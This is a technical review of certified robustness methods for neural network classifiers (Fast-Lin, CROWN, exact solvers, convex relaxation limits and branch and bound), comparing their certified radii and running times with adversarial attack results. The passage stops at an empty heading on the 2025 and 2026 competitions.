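| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CROWN's gain | Attack | Attack / Fast-Lin | Attack / CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 x [1024] | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 9% | 0.129 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
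| MNIST 3 x [1024] | 0.02216 | 0.02576 | 16% | 0.148 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| MNIST 4 x [1024] | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 0.130 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 5 x [2048] | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 25% | 0.0235 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 6 x [2048] | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 27% | 0.0187 | 20.7 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 7 x [1024] | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 0.0218 | 16.3 | 12.9 |

The ratio of the attack's distortion to the certified radius is the product of two errors: the factor by which the certified radius falls below r0 and the factor by which the attack's distortion exceeds r0. On 3 x [20], where r0 is known, the attack succeeded at 3.5 times Fast-Lin's radius. Fast-Lin's radius was too small by a factor of 3.0, and the attack's distortion was too large by a factor of 1.2.

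Nobody has such a breakdown for the wide networks, but loose certificates probably explain most of the growth. Between two and four layers on MNIST, Fast-Lin's radius fell to about a quarter of its value, while the attack's distance hardly changed. The CLEVER estimate did not fall (0.071, 0.072 and 0.079 for two, three and four layers). If r0 had also fallen to a quarter, both the attack and the estimate would have missed the drop. This is possible, since both rely on gradients at particular points and could fail for the same reason.

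These networks also differ in more than depth. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network has half as many neurons per layer as the six-layer one, and its ratio is smaller. Weng and colleagues also chose the weight decay separately for each network, and smaller weights make all these certificates tighter.

Across all norms and target classes, CROWN's gain over Fast-Lin also grows with depth, from about 8% with two layers to 28% on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. But the gap grows much faster. On the four-layer MNIST network, a 21% gain reduces the ratio only from 15.8 to 13.1.

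### Certificates that hardly notice the target

On deep networks, the certified radius depends little on which class the attacker targets. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed an average l-infinity change of 0.0077 to reach the runner-up class and 0.0287 to reach the least likely one, almost four times as much. Fast-Lin's certified radii for the same two targets were 0.00075 and 0.00095, a difference of 27%. The attack's average change was therefore about 10 times the certified radius for the runner-up class and 30 times for the least likely one.

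A likely explanation is that the bounds in a deep network widen very quickly once epsilon passes a certain size, so a small further increase is enough to use up the larger margin of a distant class.

The average certified radius also depends on the attacker's target. An attacker who only wants a mistake will take whichever class is nearest, so the radius against all rivals matters for most purposes. For the three-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin's average was 0.0181 against all rivals and 0.0222 against a random class. For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.00136 and 0.00170. The random-target averages in the tables therefore overstate the general guarantee by roughly a quarter on these two networks.

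### When the product of layer norms wins

Multiplying the layers' norms is the oldest and crudest of these certificates, and it gives very small radii in the l-infinity norm. For random targets on MNIST, it certified radii of 0.0026 with two layers, 0.00007 with three and 0.00001 with four. On the CIFAR-10 networks, its l-infinity radii rounded to zero at five decimal places.

For l-2 changes on the four-layer MNIST network, it came much closer and in one case did better than Fast-Lin.

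| Target class | Layer norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runner-up | 0.110 | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.196 | 1.24 |
| random | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 1.89 |
| least likely | 0.237 | 0.074 | 0.207 | 0.251 | 2.45 |

Fast-Lin's radius changes little with the target class, which is a disadvantage here. The product of the norms is the same for every input, so the radius computed from it rises in proportion to the margin. That radius more than doubles from the runner-up to the least likely class, much as the attack's distance does, while Fast-Lin's grows by only 27%. CROWN still certifies a larger radius for all three targets, but by only 6% for the least likely class.

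The product's radius for a random target was larger with four layers (0.177) than with three (0.102). An extra layer would normally be expected to loosen this bound, so the four-layer network must have smaller layer norms relative to its margins. The separately chosen weight decay may explain this, which is another reason not to attribute every difference between these networks to depth.

In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) rank general Lipschitz methods as the loosest deterministic certificates and say they can prove useful robustness only for l-2 changes. This fits the product of layer norms, but Fast-Lip's l-1 result on the two-layer network is a clear exception.

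### Networks trained to resist attacks

Weng and colleagues also applied their certificates to MNIST networks trained with defensive distillation or adversarial training, both defences against attacks. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened class probabilities. The adversarial training used images attacked with l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. The table shows Fast-Lin's l-infinity radii.

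| Network | Target class | No defence | Distillation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 x [1024] | runner-up | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.147 |
| | random | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.173 |
| | least likely | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
| 4 x [1024] | runner-up | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| | random | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.112 |
| | least likely | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

Adversarial training increased the certified radius about eightfold with three layers and about fourteenfold with four. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 97.3% with three layers and from 98.6% to 98.1% with four. Distillation increased the radius by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6.

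The radii of the adversarially trained networks are between a third and two thirds of the desired 0.3, though the paper calls them "close to the desired robustness guarantee". Since no radius is negative, an average radius of 0.096 means that at most 32% of the images can be certified at 0.3. For the three-layer network, the same argument gives at most 49%.

These figures cannot show how much more robust the defences made the networks, because the paper gives neither exact values nor attack distances for the defended networks. Training can increase the certified radius by increasing r0, by tightening the bounds, or both. For distillation, a doubling of the certified radius could come entirely from tighter bounds.

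Fast-Lip's radii for the adversarially trained networks were smaller, from 0.041 to 0.139. For the undefended four-layer network with a random target, one of the paper's tables gives a Fast-Lip radius of 0.00145 and another gives 0.00264, although the two tables agree almost exactly on Fast-Lin. Adversarial training therefore increased Fast-Lip's radius by a factor of 35 or 19, depending on which table is right.

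### Networks trained for the certificate itself

The gap is much smaller when networks are trained directly on the bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* includes exact results for convolutional MNIST networks trained with Wong and Kolter's dual bounds, which follow the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin. Each network has 4,804 ReLUs. The table gives the share of test images that kept their correct class under l-infinity changes of up to epsilon. The attack column comes from a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack within that limit.

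| Epsilon | Certified by the dual bounds | Exact | Survived the PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.3 | 65.0% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 51.0% | 60.8% |

The bounds certified 98% of the images that were actually robust at 0.1, and 74% at 0.4. Network size also matters. On a larger convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs, also trained for 0.3, the bounds certified 58.0% of the images, while exact verification showed that between 75.8% and 75.9% were robust.

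The last column shows how far an attack can overestimate robustness. PGD missed few adversarial examples at a radius of 0.1, but at 0.4 its error was 9.8 percentage points, not much smaller than the certificate's 13.5. The misses were concentrated on images whose r0 was close to epsilon. A plain attack can therefore estimate robustness well at small radii but be misleading at large ones.

An exact verifier was also run on a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on attacked images and not to improve any certificate. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier proved 90.3% of the images robust, while the best earlier certificate, from the Lagrangian dual method, had covered 84.6%. Adversarial training can therefore produce robustness that a fast certificate only partly confirms.

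### Certified accuracy across methods

Researchers now usually report certified accuracy instead of an average radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a method proves safe at a fixed epsilon. Li and colleagues used this measure to compare more than 20 verification and training methods on one software platform.

They found that exact verifiers were the best choice on small networks. On larger ones, linear relaxations such as CROWN usually did best among the deterministic methods, because exact verifiers were too slow and the other bounds were so loose that they certified almost nothing. Even the linear relaxations remained far below the upper limit set by the PGD attack. This agrees with the 2018 figures, although certified accuracy cannot be converted into average radii.

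The benchmark also found that a certificate works well only on networks trained in a way that suits it. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, interval bounds and CROWN certified many images while the other methods failed. A network trained to classify noisy images correctly can have many unstable neurons, in which case linear relaxations do poorly on it. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean only that the certificate doesn't suit the network.

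Li and colleagues later updated the survey with a leaderboard of results published up to 1 August 2022. The table shows the best l-infinity results. Smooth layers are designed to have a small, known Lipschitz constant. The probabilistic results come from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, typically 99.9%, and applies to the vote rather than the original network.

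| Dataset and epsilon | Best deterministic result | Method | Best probabilistic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | interval arithmetic | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.20% | smooth layers | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.5% | linear bounds | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.06% | smooth layers | – |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | none above zero | – | 38.2% |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best networks certified with linear bounds reached 92.98% certified accuracy, close to the highest results. No method could have certified more than 49% of images at that radius for the adversarially trained three-layer network of 2018. Much of the improvement came from training, since networks certified with interval arithmetic, one of the loosest methods, reached 93.10%.

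Certification was much harder on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks classified more than 90% of clean images correctly, and the best defended networks kept more than 65% accuracy under strong attacks, but certified accuracy at 8/255 was only 40%. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in many classes, no deterministic method certified any images for l-infinity changes, but one certified 49% of the test images for l-1 changes of up to 1.0.

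These records are more than four years old and may not represent the state of the art in 2025 or 2026. At least one has been surpassed. In 2024, Balauca and colleagues cited an interval-based result of 63.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which is 2.7 percentage points above the best deterministic figure in the table.

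## How fast the methods were

Fast-Lin took 37 to 62 seconds on one processor core to certify a radius for an image on a CIFAR-10 network with 10,240 hidden neurons. Reluplex averaged 11.6 hours per image on an MNIST network with 40, but it computes the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly, while Fast-Lin computes a lower bound on it. Some of the published speed ratios also need explanation.

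### Counting the multiplications

For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's running time as O(m²n³), meaning that it grows no faster than m²n³. Fast-Lin has the same bound. To bound one layer, both methods keep a row of coefficients for each of its n neurons. Moving these rows back past one earlier layer requires multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. The second layer needs one such product, the third needs two, and so on, so m layers need m(m − 1)/2 products. Fast-Lin saves matrices from one layer to the next, but it still needs a product for every earlier layer because its corrections H and T depend on all the intermediate matrices.

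Weng and colleagues say that the main step has a "similar cost of forward propagation", and the CROWN paper repeats the comparison. Forward propagation, which passes an input through the network's layers to produce class scores, takes about mn² multiplications for one input. Bounding the last layer takes about mn³, as many as passing n inputs through the network. The comparison is therefore fair for a large batch of images but not for a single one.

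For the largest network in the two papers, 6 x [2048] for CIFAR-10, classifying one image takes about 23 million multiplications. Testing one value of epsilon with Fast-Lin takes about 103 billion, as many as classifying 4,500 images, and the binary search may test up to 15 values.

An exact count of the products also predicts the measured times better than the formula does. By the formula, 6 x [2048] should take 5.9 times as long as 7 x [1024]. The exact count gives a ratio of 3.8, because it accounts for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and for the last layer, which Fast-Lin reduces to a single margin. The measured ratio was about 3.5 in all three norms. A two-layer network needs no product of two large matrices, since the first layer's bounds come straight from its weights and the margin has only one row. This explains why adding one hidden layer to the 2 x [1024] network made Fast-Lin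 seven times slower.

### Times on one core

Weng and colleagues ran every method in a single thread on a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon processor. They wrote their own code in Python and solved the linear programs with Gurobi, a fast commercial solver. The table gives the average time per image for the whole search for a radius, with l-infinity changes and random target classes.

| Network | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | LP | LP-Full | Reluplex |
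|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 x [20] | 3.25 ms | 5.53 ms | 0.234 s | 1.93 s | 38 s |
| MNIST 3 x [20] | 6.12 ms | 5.23 ms | 0.291 s | 7.16 s | 11.6 h |
| MNIST 2 x [1024] | 0.156 s | 0.219 s | 20.8 s | – | – |
| MNIST 3 x [1024] | 1.12 s | 1.11 s | 52.7 s | – | – |
| MNIST 4 x [1024] | 2.25 s | 3.08 s | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 5 x [2048] | 26.2 s | 78.1 s | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 6 x [2048] | 37.0 s | 119 s | – | – | – |
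| CIFAR-10 7 x [1024] | 10.6 s | 29.2 s | – | – | – |

Reluplex took about 12,000 times as long as Fast-Lin on the smaller toy network and nearly seven million times as long on the larger one. The paper's claim of "more than 10,000 times faster" reflects only the smaller network's result. The larger network has a second hidden layer of 20 neurons, which roughly doubled Fast-Lin's time and multiplied Reluplex's by 1,100. Reluplex took 11.6 hours per image on this network, so 100 images would take 48 days on one core.

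Fast-Lip was slower than Fast-Lin on the deep networks, where its radii were also much smaller. On 6 x [2048] it took three times as long and certified a radius less than a tenth as large. It was slightly faster on two of the three-layer networks. This is odd because Fast-Lip has to run Fast-Lin to find the unstable neurons. Perhaps its search tested fewer values of epsilon. For l-1 changes on 2 x [1024], the case where Fast-Lip certified the largest radius, it took 1.40 seconds, ten times as long as Fast-Lin.

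### What "33 to 14,000 times" compares

Weng and colleagues report in the abstract of the Fast-Lin paper that their algorithms are 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programming. For each network, norm and target class, they compared the running time of whichever of their two methods certified the larger radius with that of the better linear program. The two ends of the range therefore come from different pairs of methods.

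The low end of the speedup range over LP comes from l-1 changes on the 2 x [1024] network with the runner-up class as target. Fast-Lip certified a larger radius than Fast-Lin in this test and took 1.17 seconds, against 38.9 seconds for LP. Fast-Lin took 0.117 seconds, so it was 332 times as fast as LP.

Fast-Lin's largest speedup was for l-1 changes on the toy network 3 x [20] with a random target, where it took 5.56 milliseconds and LP-Full took 82 seconds. LP-Full certified a radius a quarter larger than Fast-Lin's. Fast-Lin was 264 times faster than the LP baseline that needs less computation.

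Small differences in radius can change these ratios a lot. For the least likely class on the same toy network, the reported ratio drops from over 14,000 to 1,304, although no method's time changed much. Fast-Lip's average radius there was 3.80 and Fast-Lin's was 3.75, so the ratio uses Fast-Lip's time instead, and Fast-Lip is about eleven times slower than Fast-Lin on this task.

The most informative comparison is probably between Fast-Lin and LP on the wide networks in the l-infinity norm, where Fast-Lin was 42 to 172 times faster and its radii were 9% to 10% smaller. Even this comparison measures only the final step, because LP takes its hidden-layer bounds from Fast-Lin. On 3 x [1024], LP took 52.7 seconds for up to 15 tests, or at least 3.5 seconds per test, and nearly all of each test was spent solving one linear program. In the l-2 norm, the ball has a curved surface, so the baseline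 needs a slower solver that handles quadratic constraints, and Fast-Lin was 487 to 3,305 times faster.

Fast-Lin's speed advantage over LP is larger when the certificate has to cover every rival class. LP must solve a separate program for each rival, while Fast-Lin can reuse its hidden-layer bounds. On the 3 x [1024] network, covering all rivals in the l-infinity norm took LP 227 seconds and Fast-Lin 0.9 seconds. This made Fast-Lin 248 times as fast, compared with 47 times for a single random target.

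### The cost of CROWN's second matrix

CROWN carries two coefficient matrices, Λ and Ω, back through the layers, while Fast-Lin carries only one. Using different slopes in different rows adds little work, because multiplying each entry by its own slope takes n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the matrix product. CROWN should therefore need about twice as much computation as Fast-Lin.

Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on a newer processor, again in a single thread. Fast-Lin ran faster than in the previous table on every network except 2 x [1024]. The times below are for l-infinity changes and random targets.

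| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 x [1024] | 0.176 s | 0.166 s | 0.9 |
| MNIST 3 x [1024] | 0.782 s | 1.37 s | 1.8 |
| MNIST 4 x [1024] | 1.53 s | 3.57 s | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 5 x [2048] | 19.6 s | 36.7 s | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 6 x [2048] | 28.1 s | 49.3 s | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 7 x [1024] | 8.98 s | 16.7 s | 1.9 |

According to the paper, CROWN's computation time "increased by less than 2X over Fast-Lin". This is true of every network except 4 x [1024], where CROWN took more than twice as long for five of the nine combinations of norm and target class. On the two-layer network, CROWN was slightly faster than Fast-Lin for all nine combinations. This fits the count above, because that network has no large products to double.

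### Speed against an exact answer

Reluplex takes much longer than Fast-Lin, but it finds r0 itself. Fast-Lin's radius was two to three and a half times too small on the same networks, and running it for longer would not close that gap. The seven-million-fold difference in running time therefore reflects the extra computation needed for an exact answer as much as the quality of the algorithms.

The time needed to find r0 also fell quickly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* presents a solver that finds r0 on the same toy networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. A speed-up of that size would cut Reluplex's 11.6 hours to between 42 seconds and 7 minutes, still thousands of times longer than Fast-Lin's 6 milliseconds. Hardware could account for up to a factor of about nine in the speed-up, because the solver ran on eight 2.2 GHz CPUs,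 while Weng and colleagues ran Reluplex on a single thread.

Much of the solver's speed comes from finding good pre-activation bounds before the search begins. It starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. The solver was tested on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, with one feature removed at a time. With all features on, it took 3.52 seconds per image to determine whether changes of up to 0.1 were safe. Using linear programs for every neuron from the start raised this to 7.77 seconds.

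Changing how the solver encoded each ReLU had a far larger effect on the time. Some earlier solvers replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 3, this widens the range to −3 to 3 and raises the relaxation's upper line at an input of 0 from about 0.1 to 1.5. With this substitution, the average time rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds.

The solver's running time depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. The table covers MNIST networks trained to be robust, tested with l-infinity changes of up to 0.1.

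| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.69 s |
| Fully connected, semidefinite certificate | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| Small convolutional, dual linear program | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional, attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, dual linear program | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |

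The solver took almost seven times as long on the network with 500 ReLUs as on the one with 48,064. It averaged 15 seconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, reaching its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. That network is ten times larger than any in the Fast-Lin and CROWN papers, but its training had made it easy to verify, and each run tested a single epsilon instead of searching for a radius. Fast-Lin and CROWN compute about the same matrix products regardless of how many neurons are unstable, so their running times are far easier to predict.

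An exact solver with a time limit can also fail to verify images that a loose certificate proves safe. On the network with 500 ReLUs, the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on 372 images that the semidefinite certificate used in training proved safe.

### The same bounds on graphics processors

Graphics processors compute matrix products quickly because they perform thousands of multiplications at once. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that computes CROWN's bounds for networks written in PyTorch. Earlier programs handled only particular architectures. auto_LiRPA works through a network's operations one by one, much as PyTorch does to compute gradients, so it also covers residual networks and transformers without a new derivation for each.

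Arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. Xu and colleagues used Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti cards, which each peak at roughly 11 trillion operations per second. Testing one epsilon on the 6 x [2048] network with Fast-Lin takes about 206 billion multiplications and additions, which would take one card 0.02 seconds at its peak rate. Real programs run slower than that, but the margin is large, since the same test took at least 2.5 seconds on Weng and colleagues' processor.

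Memory is a tighter constraint than time. In the convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs, the first layer has 25,088 neurons and the third has 12,544. A full matrix of coefficients linking these two layers has 315 million entries and takes up about 1.3 gigabytes for a single image, and CROWN needs two such matrices.

Xu and colleagues write that full CROWN "cannot scale to large graphs" because it computes a backward bound for every neuron. They describe faster combinations. The computation each one needs is easiest to compare in units of one forward pass. The last column gives the values from their formulas for a 6 x [2048] network, ignoring constant factors.

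| Method | Cost grows with | On 6 x [2048] |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic throughout | one pass | 1 |
| Intervals for hidden layers, backward bounds for the output | number of outputs | 10 |
| Linear bounds carried forward from the input | number of inputs that can change | 3,072 |
| Full CROWN | number of neurons to bound | about 10,000 |

Fast-Lin took exactly 4,500 passes, less than half the previous figure, because bounds for early layers are calculated through fewer layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) still describes first bounding the hidden neurons with a method such as interval arithmetic, then calculating backward with essentially the same recurrence as Fast-Lin.

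The bounds that take the least computation can certify very little on a network that wasn't trained for them. Xu and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained transformer that classified the sentiment of film reviews with 82.0% accuracy. When an attacker could replace one word with a synonym, interval arithmetic certified 0.6% of the test sentences. Linear bounds propagated forward through the network certified 60.6%, and adding a backward pass for the output raised this to 65.0%.

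For certified training, Xu and colleagues combined interval bounds with a backward pass for the output, as CROWN-IBP does, and reduced the computation further with loss fusion. The usual approach bounds the margin against each rival class and computes the training loss from those bounds. Loss fusion treats the loss as the network's only output, so the backward pass carries one row of coefficients instead of one per class. The table gives seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training images on four graphics cards.

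| Network | Ordinary training | Intervals | Backward bounds | With loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-layer convolutional | 11.9 | 22.2 | 56.1 | 33.4 |
| ResNeXt | 14.8 | 32.4 | 132.7 | 55.8 |
| WideResNet | 19.4 | 43.7 | out of memory | 74.8 |
| DenseNet | 22.1 | 54.4 | out of memory | 90.8 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even the slowest of these runs spent less than 3 milliseconds on each image, including updating the weights. This can't be compared directly with Fast-Lin's 37 seconds, which covered up to 15 tests with backward bounds on every hidden neuron. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, backward bounds without loss fusion ran out of memory on all four kinds of network. With loss fusion, training took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training.

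## How a certificate can fall short: loose bounds and rounding errors

A certificate is loose if it fails to certify a ball that is safe, and unsound if it certifies a ball that contains an adversarial example. Unsoundness is worse because the user relies on a false guarantee, while a loose certificate only gives the user less information.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every ball it certifies is safe, and as complete if it certifies every safe ball. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. In exact arithmetic, Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN are sound but incomplete.

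### The triangle around one ReLU

The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers used in Planet, bounds an unstable ReLU with one line above and two below. It is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so one that contains (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) must contain the whole triangle between them.

Fast-Lin and CROWN replace the triangle's two lower sides with a single line, so they don't need to solve linear programs. For l = −1 and u = 3, the triangle has an area of 1.5, while the region between the upper and lower lines has an area of 2 for CROWN and 3 for Fast-Lin.

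### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that solving the linear programs does not remove most of the looseness, so most of it does not come from the missing lower line.

Salman and colleagues placed Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepZ, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's dual bounds in one framework. Each of these methods encloses every neuron's activation function in a separate convex region, then minimises the margin over the relaxed network, exactly or approximately. None can give a tighter bound than a method that uses the smallest convex region for every neuron and finds the exact minimum. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

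Taking the Lagrangian dual of the original problem with its exact ReLUs, instead of relaxing them first, does not avoid the limit. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from this dual is the same as the best bound from the triangle relaxation. The result also holds for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over separate groups of values.

Alpha-CROWN doesn't cross the barrier either. It can beat a linear program that uses loose values of l and u, but not one whose l and u also come from linear programs over the triangles. Fast-Lip is outside the framework because it bounds slopes, which is why it could certify a larger l-1 radius than a linear program.

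The theory does not establish how much the barrier matters in practice, so Salman and colleagues measured it. They solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of the hidden neurons, and then one more for each rival class. Weng and colleagues had done the same with their LP-Full baseline, but only on networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. The experiments by Salman and colleagues ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

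The table covers an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. It gives bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some l-infinity change of up to epsilon. The PGD attack gives a lower bound on this error, and certificates give upper bounds. The last column comes from Wong and Kolter's fast algorithm. The exact verifier ran for up to an hour per image, and the table gives a range where some images remained undecided.

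| Training | Epsilon | PGD attack | Exact verifier | Linear programs | Fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| dual bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| dual bounds | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

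At epsilon = 0.02, the exact verifier proved that the ordinarily trained network's robust error is at most 13.5%, but the linear programs only proved a bound of 26.4%. Therefore, at least 12.9% of the test images are safe but cannot be certified by any method in the framework. Across the networks in this experiment that were not trained with dual bounds, solving the linear programs closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between the fast algorithm's upper bound on robust error and the attack's lower bound.

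On the network trained with dual bounds for epsilon = 0.3, the linear programs almost matched the exact answer. But that network misclassified 39% of the images even without an attack, so the tight bound has little practical use.

Salman and colleagues also searched for certified radii, using ten images from each dataset. The attack succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and at 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. Ten images is a small sample, and as in the 2018 comparisons, part of each gap is due to the attack. The barrier also matters less in certified training, which can produce weights that make even interval bounds fairly tight.

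### Relaxing several neurons together

The maximum of two numbers is a simple example of how the triangle can give a loose bound. A network can compute max(x1, x2) as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the value entering the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper side is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. A margin of 1.2 − max(x1, x2) is therefore never below 0.2 for these inputs, but the triangle gives a lower bound of −0.3.

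Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that relaxations of single neurons can't give an exact analysis of some convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions of several inputs, however one builds the ReLU network. The maximum of two inputs is one of these functions.

The triangle is loose here because it uses only the range of x1 − x2. It does not use the fact that x1 − x2 can equal 1 only when x2 is 0. A relaxation that considers the ReLU together with x2 can add a constraint on the ReLU's output, h:

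h ≤ 1 − x2

which holds because x1 is at most 1. The network's output, x2 + h, is then at most 1, which is exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use this example to introduce multi-neuron relaxations, whose constraints link the values of several neurons. They extend it to the maximum of any number of inputs by taking the maximum of two at a time.

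*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the 2019 barrier by using a tighter relaxation of each neuron, without considering several ReLUs jointly. In its experiments, a fast bound-propagation algorithm with the new constraints did better than the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

Multi-neuron constraints take much more computation than single-neuron ones. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore computes them only for a small set of neurons whose single-neuron bounds are probably too loose, and uses ordinary bounds for the rest.

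Even unlimited computation would not make such a relaxation complete. Mao and colleagues construct a network in which two hidden values, u1 and u2, can take any non-negative values that add up to at most 1. Either value can also rise as far as 2, but only while the other is 0. The later layers compute

|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

This function is at least 1 at every pair of values the network can produce. But a convex region that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0. A relaxation that treats one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it considers all the layer's neurons together. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

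Mao and colleagues extended this result to relaxations that treat several consecutive layers jointly. If a relaxation treats any fixed fraction of the layers jointly, but not all of them, they can add layers that pass their inputs on unchanged until the relaxation no longer treats both parts of the network together. They conclude that the barrier applies to all convex relaxations and propose calling it the "universal convex barrier". They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof.

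The same paper shows that extra layers can make a multi-neuron relaxation exact by clipping the output to its true range. This isn't a usable algorithm because it requires knowing the true range in advance.

### Splitting neurons and bounding each part

Branch and bound makes relaxations complete by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier first bounds the margin over the whole ball. If this bound is not positive, it splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases, which removes that neuron's relaxation error. Reluplex splits neurons in the same way. The verifier bounds the margin again in each case, discards the cases it can prove safe and keeps splitting the others. When no unstable neurons remain in a case, a linear program can settle it exactly.

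For max(x1, x2), one split is enough. The network outputs x1 if x1 ≥ x2 and x2 otherwise, and both are at most 1.

Splitting a ReLU into cases sometimes helps only if the bound also uses the condition that defines each case. In the earlier example, the margin is ReLU(y) + 0.5 with y = x1 + x2 + 1, and CROWN's lower bound at x0 = (0, 0) and epsilon = 1 is −0.5. If y ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs zero and the margin is exactly 0.5. If y ≥ 0, the margin is y + 0.5. CROWN minimises this over the entire ball, including inputs where y is −1, so it still gets −0.5 and the split does not improve the bound.

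*Beta-CROWN* (2021), by Shiqi Wang and colleagues, includes the condition in the bound by means of a multiplier. Since y is not negative in this case, subtracting β·y for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the function, so

y + 0.5 ≥ (1 − β)·y + 0.5

With β = 1, the terms in y cancel and the lower bound is 0.5, which is exact. This now proves the decision safe, and the same argument works for every epsilon.

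Larger networks have one such multiplier for each split neuron. Every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound, so beta-CROWN can tune them together with the slopes of the lower lines without a linear-programming solver. A user can also stop the search early and keep the bound found so far.

The number of cases can still double with each split, so the choice of which neuron to split first matters a great deal. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this choice as the deciding factor in scalability.

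A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases, but each case takes longer to bound. Mao and colleagues proved that branch and bound with the tightest layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more cases than with single-neuron bounds, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Their comparison concerns exact bounds and assumes that the single-neuron version stops only when every neuron is stable. A robustness verifier can stop as soon as the margin's lower bound is positive, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

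### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

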